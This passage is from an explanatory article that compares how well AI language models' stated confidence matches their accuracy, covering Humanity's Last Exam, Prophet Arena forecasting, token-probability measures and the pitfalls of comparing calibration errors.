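| 10 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |

The models in second and third place answered the same questions with almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors differ by 31 points. With 2,500 questions, chance cannot explain a difference that large. Gemini's calibration error is close to that of a model that is always certain, so its stated confidence gives users little warning of mistakes.

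The absolute values are harder to interpret because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence in its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On a benchmark of just those 100 questions, its calibration error would be 90 percentage points. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model.

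Early results showed calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%, which Scale Labs took as strong evidence that the models were making things up. The way the questions were selected probably explains part of those calibration errors, especially for the models used to filter the questions. Selection matters less for newer models, which weren't used for filtering, although the same questions may still mislead them.

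Figures for the newest models are scarce. The leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September study of AI agents that answer questions, has results for two slightly older models. Among answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave with at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. There were only 20 such answers, but at that confidence chance would give a standard deviation of three points, so a gap of 16 points is hard to dismiss as chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

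*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) asked a model how likely it was to settle each of 87 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
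| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model solved nine conjectures, or 10%, though its mean stated probability was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from assigning every conjecture 50% or the roughly 0.09 from assigning every one 10%. The probabilities were still somewhat informative, because a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. That ranking could help someone decide which conjectures to try first, but someone budgeting from the probabilities would have planned for 54 solutions instead of nine.

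### Is GPT-5 better calibrated than Llama 4 Scout?

Calibration errors are much smaller in forecasting. Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models estimate the probabilities of real events before they happen. Their main results cover 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport, with 72,136 yes-or-no questions in all. Every model received the same news and the current prices from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes.

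With ten bins, ECE ranged from 0.030 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.165 for DeepSeek-R1. The market prices had an ECE of 0.069. Yang and colleagues also tested five of the models on a random subset of 100 events.

| Model | Brier score, 1,367 events | ECE, 1,367 events | ECE, 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.117 |
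| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.036 |

On the full set, GPT-5's ECE is 0.018 lower than Llama 4 Scout's. How much this difference means depends on how many outcomes are independent. Questions about the same event are linked, since one team's victory is another's defeat. If each event counted as a single outcome and the predictions were evenly spread, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.027 by chance. If all 72,136 outcomes were independent, that average would be about 0.004. So the difference could be well within the noise or far outside it.

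The weighting is also uncertain, because the paper's formula counts every question equally, but the benchmark's software, according to AI Prophet's documentation, adjusts by default for the number of questions in each event.

The 100-event results provide a rough check that doesn't rely on these assumptions. Between the full set and the subset, the five ECE values changed by −0.031 to +0.093, with a root-mean-square change of 0.056. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so the corresponding figure for 1,367 events is about 0.015. The difference between two models' ECE values could then easily be off by 0.02. Some of the two models' errors probably cancel because they forecast the same events, but five models are too few to tell how much.

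On this evidence, a difference of 0.018 does not establish that GPT-5 is better calibrated than Llama 4 Scout. The top three models in the table are only 0.002 apart, so their order is not meaningful. DeepSeek-R1's 0.165 is too high for noise of this size to explain. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 (95% margin ±0.006) is clearly better than Llama 4 Scout's 0.219 (±0.008), so Llama is the worse forecaster, even though the evidence that it is worse calibrated is weak.

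Yang and colleagues calculated those margins by repeatedly resampling the data, but they give none for ECE. Resampling whole events, which keeps linked questions together, and recomputing the difference in ECE each time would give a margin for that difference.

### Token probabilities and the monotonic sweep

Moore and colleagues used the monotonic sweep, which picks the number of bins from the data, on 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, made up of 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On 419 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less for at least one way of calculating confidence. But the researchers tried more than a dozen ways, so the best result for each model partly reflects luck.

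Instruction training made calibration worse for many of the confidence measures, but improved it for some of them on open-ended versions of the questions. This is useful evidence about small models whose parameters anyone can download, but it provides little information about large commercial ones.

Many of the confidence measures were based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and did not estimate the chance of being right. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If these are calibrated, its top answer is right 70% of the time. But one minus the normalised entropy is only 0.32, so an entropy-based confidence would look badly miscalibrated even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

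If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the sweep stops at one bin, which can hide much of the error. This weakness is relevant to the instruction-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models, whose probabilities for the chosen answer Moore and colleagues call "actively anti-calibrated".

Moore and colleagues also conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, whose errors were 0.21 to 0.23 on the multiple-choice questions. This comparison is unfair to the people because their figure averages the gap on each question separately, while the sweep used for the models pools questions and lets opposite errors cancel. The people also did not state probabilities, so the researchers inferred their confidence from response times and from how much their answers varied.

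### Which scores can be compared?

The same model can have very different calibration errors on different questions, as three sources show for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of them, *MSQA* (2026), is a set of questions about many cultures, written in those cultures' languages.

| Questions | Measure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, mathematics and misconceptions (Dai and Wang) | ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.15 |
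| *MSQA* | ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.39 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* (Scale Labs) | Root-mean-square error | 0.51 |

The first two rows use the same formula and number of bins, so the difference between them must come mainly from the questions and how they were asked. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.08 in the first study and 0.34 on *MSQA*, where it ran with high reasoning effort. An average error of 34 percentage points is very large, so *MSQA* can call this reasonable calibration only by comparison with the other models.

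*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found, on a test with four levels of difficulty, that stated confidence changes too little with difficulty, so models look more overconfident on harder questions. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 when it is right 80% of the time and 0.50 when it is right 40% of the time. A lower ECE on an easier benchmark therefore isn't evidence of better calibration. Updating a benchmark can also shift the scores. In September 2026, the rolling version of *Humanity's Last Exam* replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which would probably make an unchanged model look more overconfident.

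The wording of the request also affects the measured calibration error. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.11 to 0.08. Comparing Llama on the 0 to 20 scale with GPT-5.2 on the 0 to 100 scale would make them look equally well calibrated, although GPT-5.2 has the lower error when both use the same scale.

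Some papers use "calibration" for a quantity other than calibration error. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks 15 models by Brier score and names Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right. Ranking the models by ECE could produce a different order, even on the same answers.

Comparisons of models' calibration errors are safest when they use the same questions, the same request for confidence and the same bins, and report a margin of error for the difference. It also helps if the models have similar accuracy, as with the second- and third-place models on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

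### Do smooth or cumulative measures change the ranking?

Few published studies seem to use these measures on language models. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares a diagram with ten equal-width bins to a kernel-smoothed one for eight languages. The binned curves for German, Hindi and Chinese are jagged and U-shaped, while the smoothed curves mostly rise steadily. The paper describes the smoothed version as more robust. It may be, but smoothing makes any curve less jagged, including one with real dips. The smoothed version also treats phrases such as "probably" as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, so smoothing is not the only difference between the two diagrams. Both diagrams pool several models, so they cannot show whether switching from one to the other would change the models' ranking.

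For models that are overconfident at every level, the ranking should hardly change. In the study of open conjectures, the model was overconfident in all five bands, so no errors cancel between them. Binned ECE and the range of the cumulative differences across the bands are both about 0.51. The maximum calibration error is higher, at 0.90, but it comes from the single conjecture in the top band. It falls to 0.57 if we ignore bands with fewer than eight conjectures.

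The choice of measure could matter more in Prophet Arena, where the errors are small and may be positive at some predicted probabilities and negative at others. But if a different measure produced a new ranking, it would need the same check against noise as the old one.
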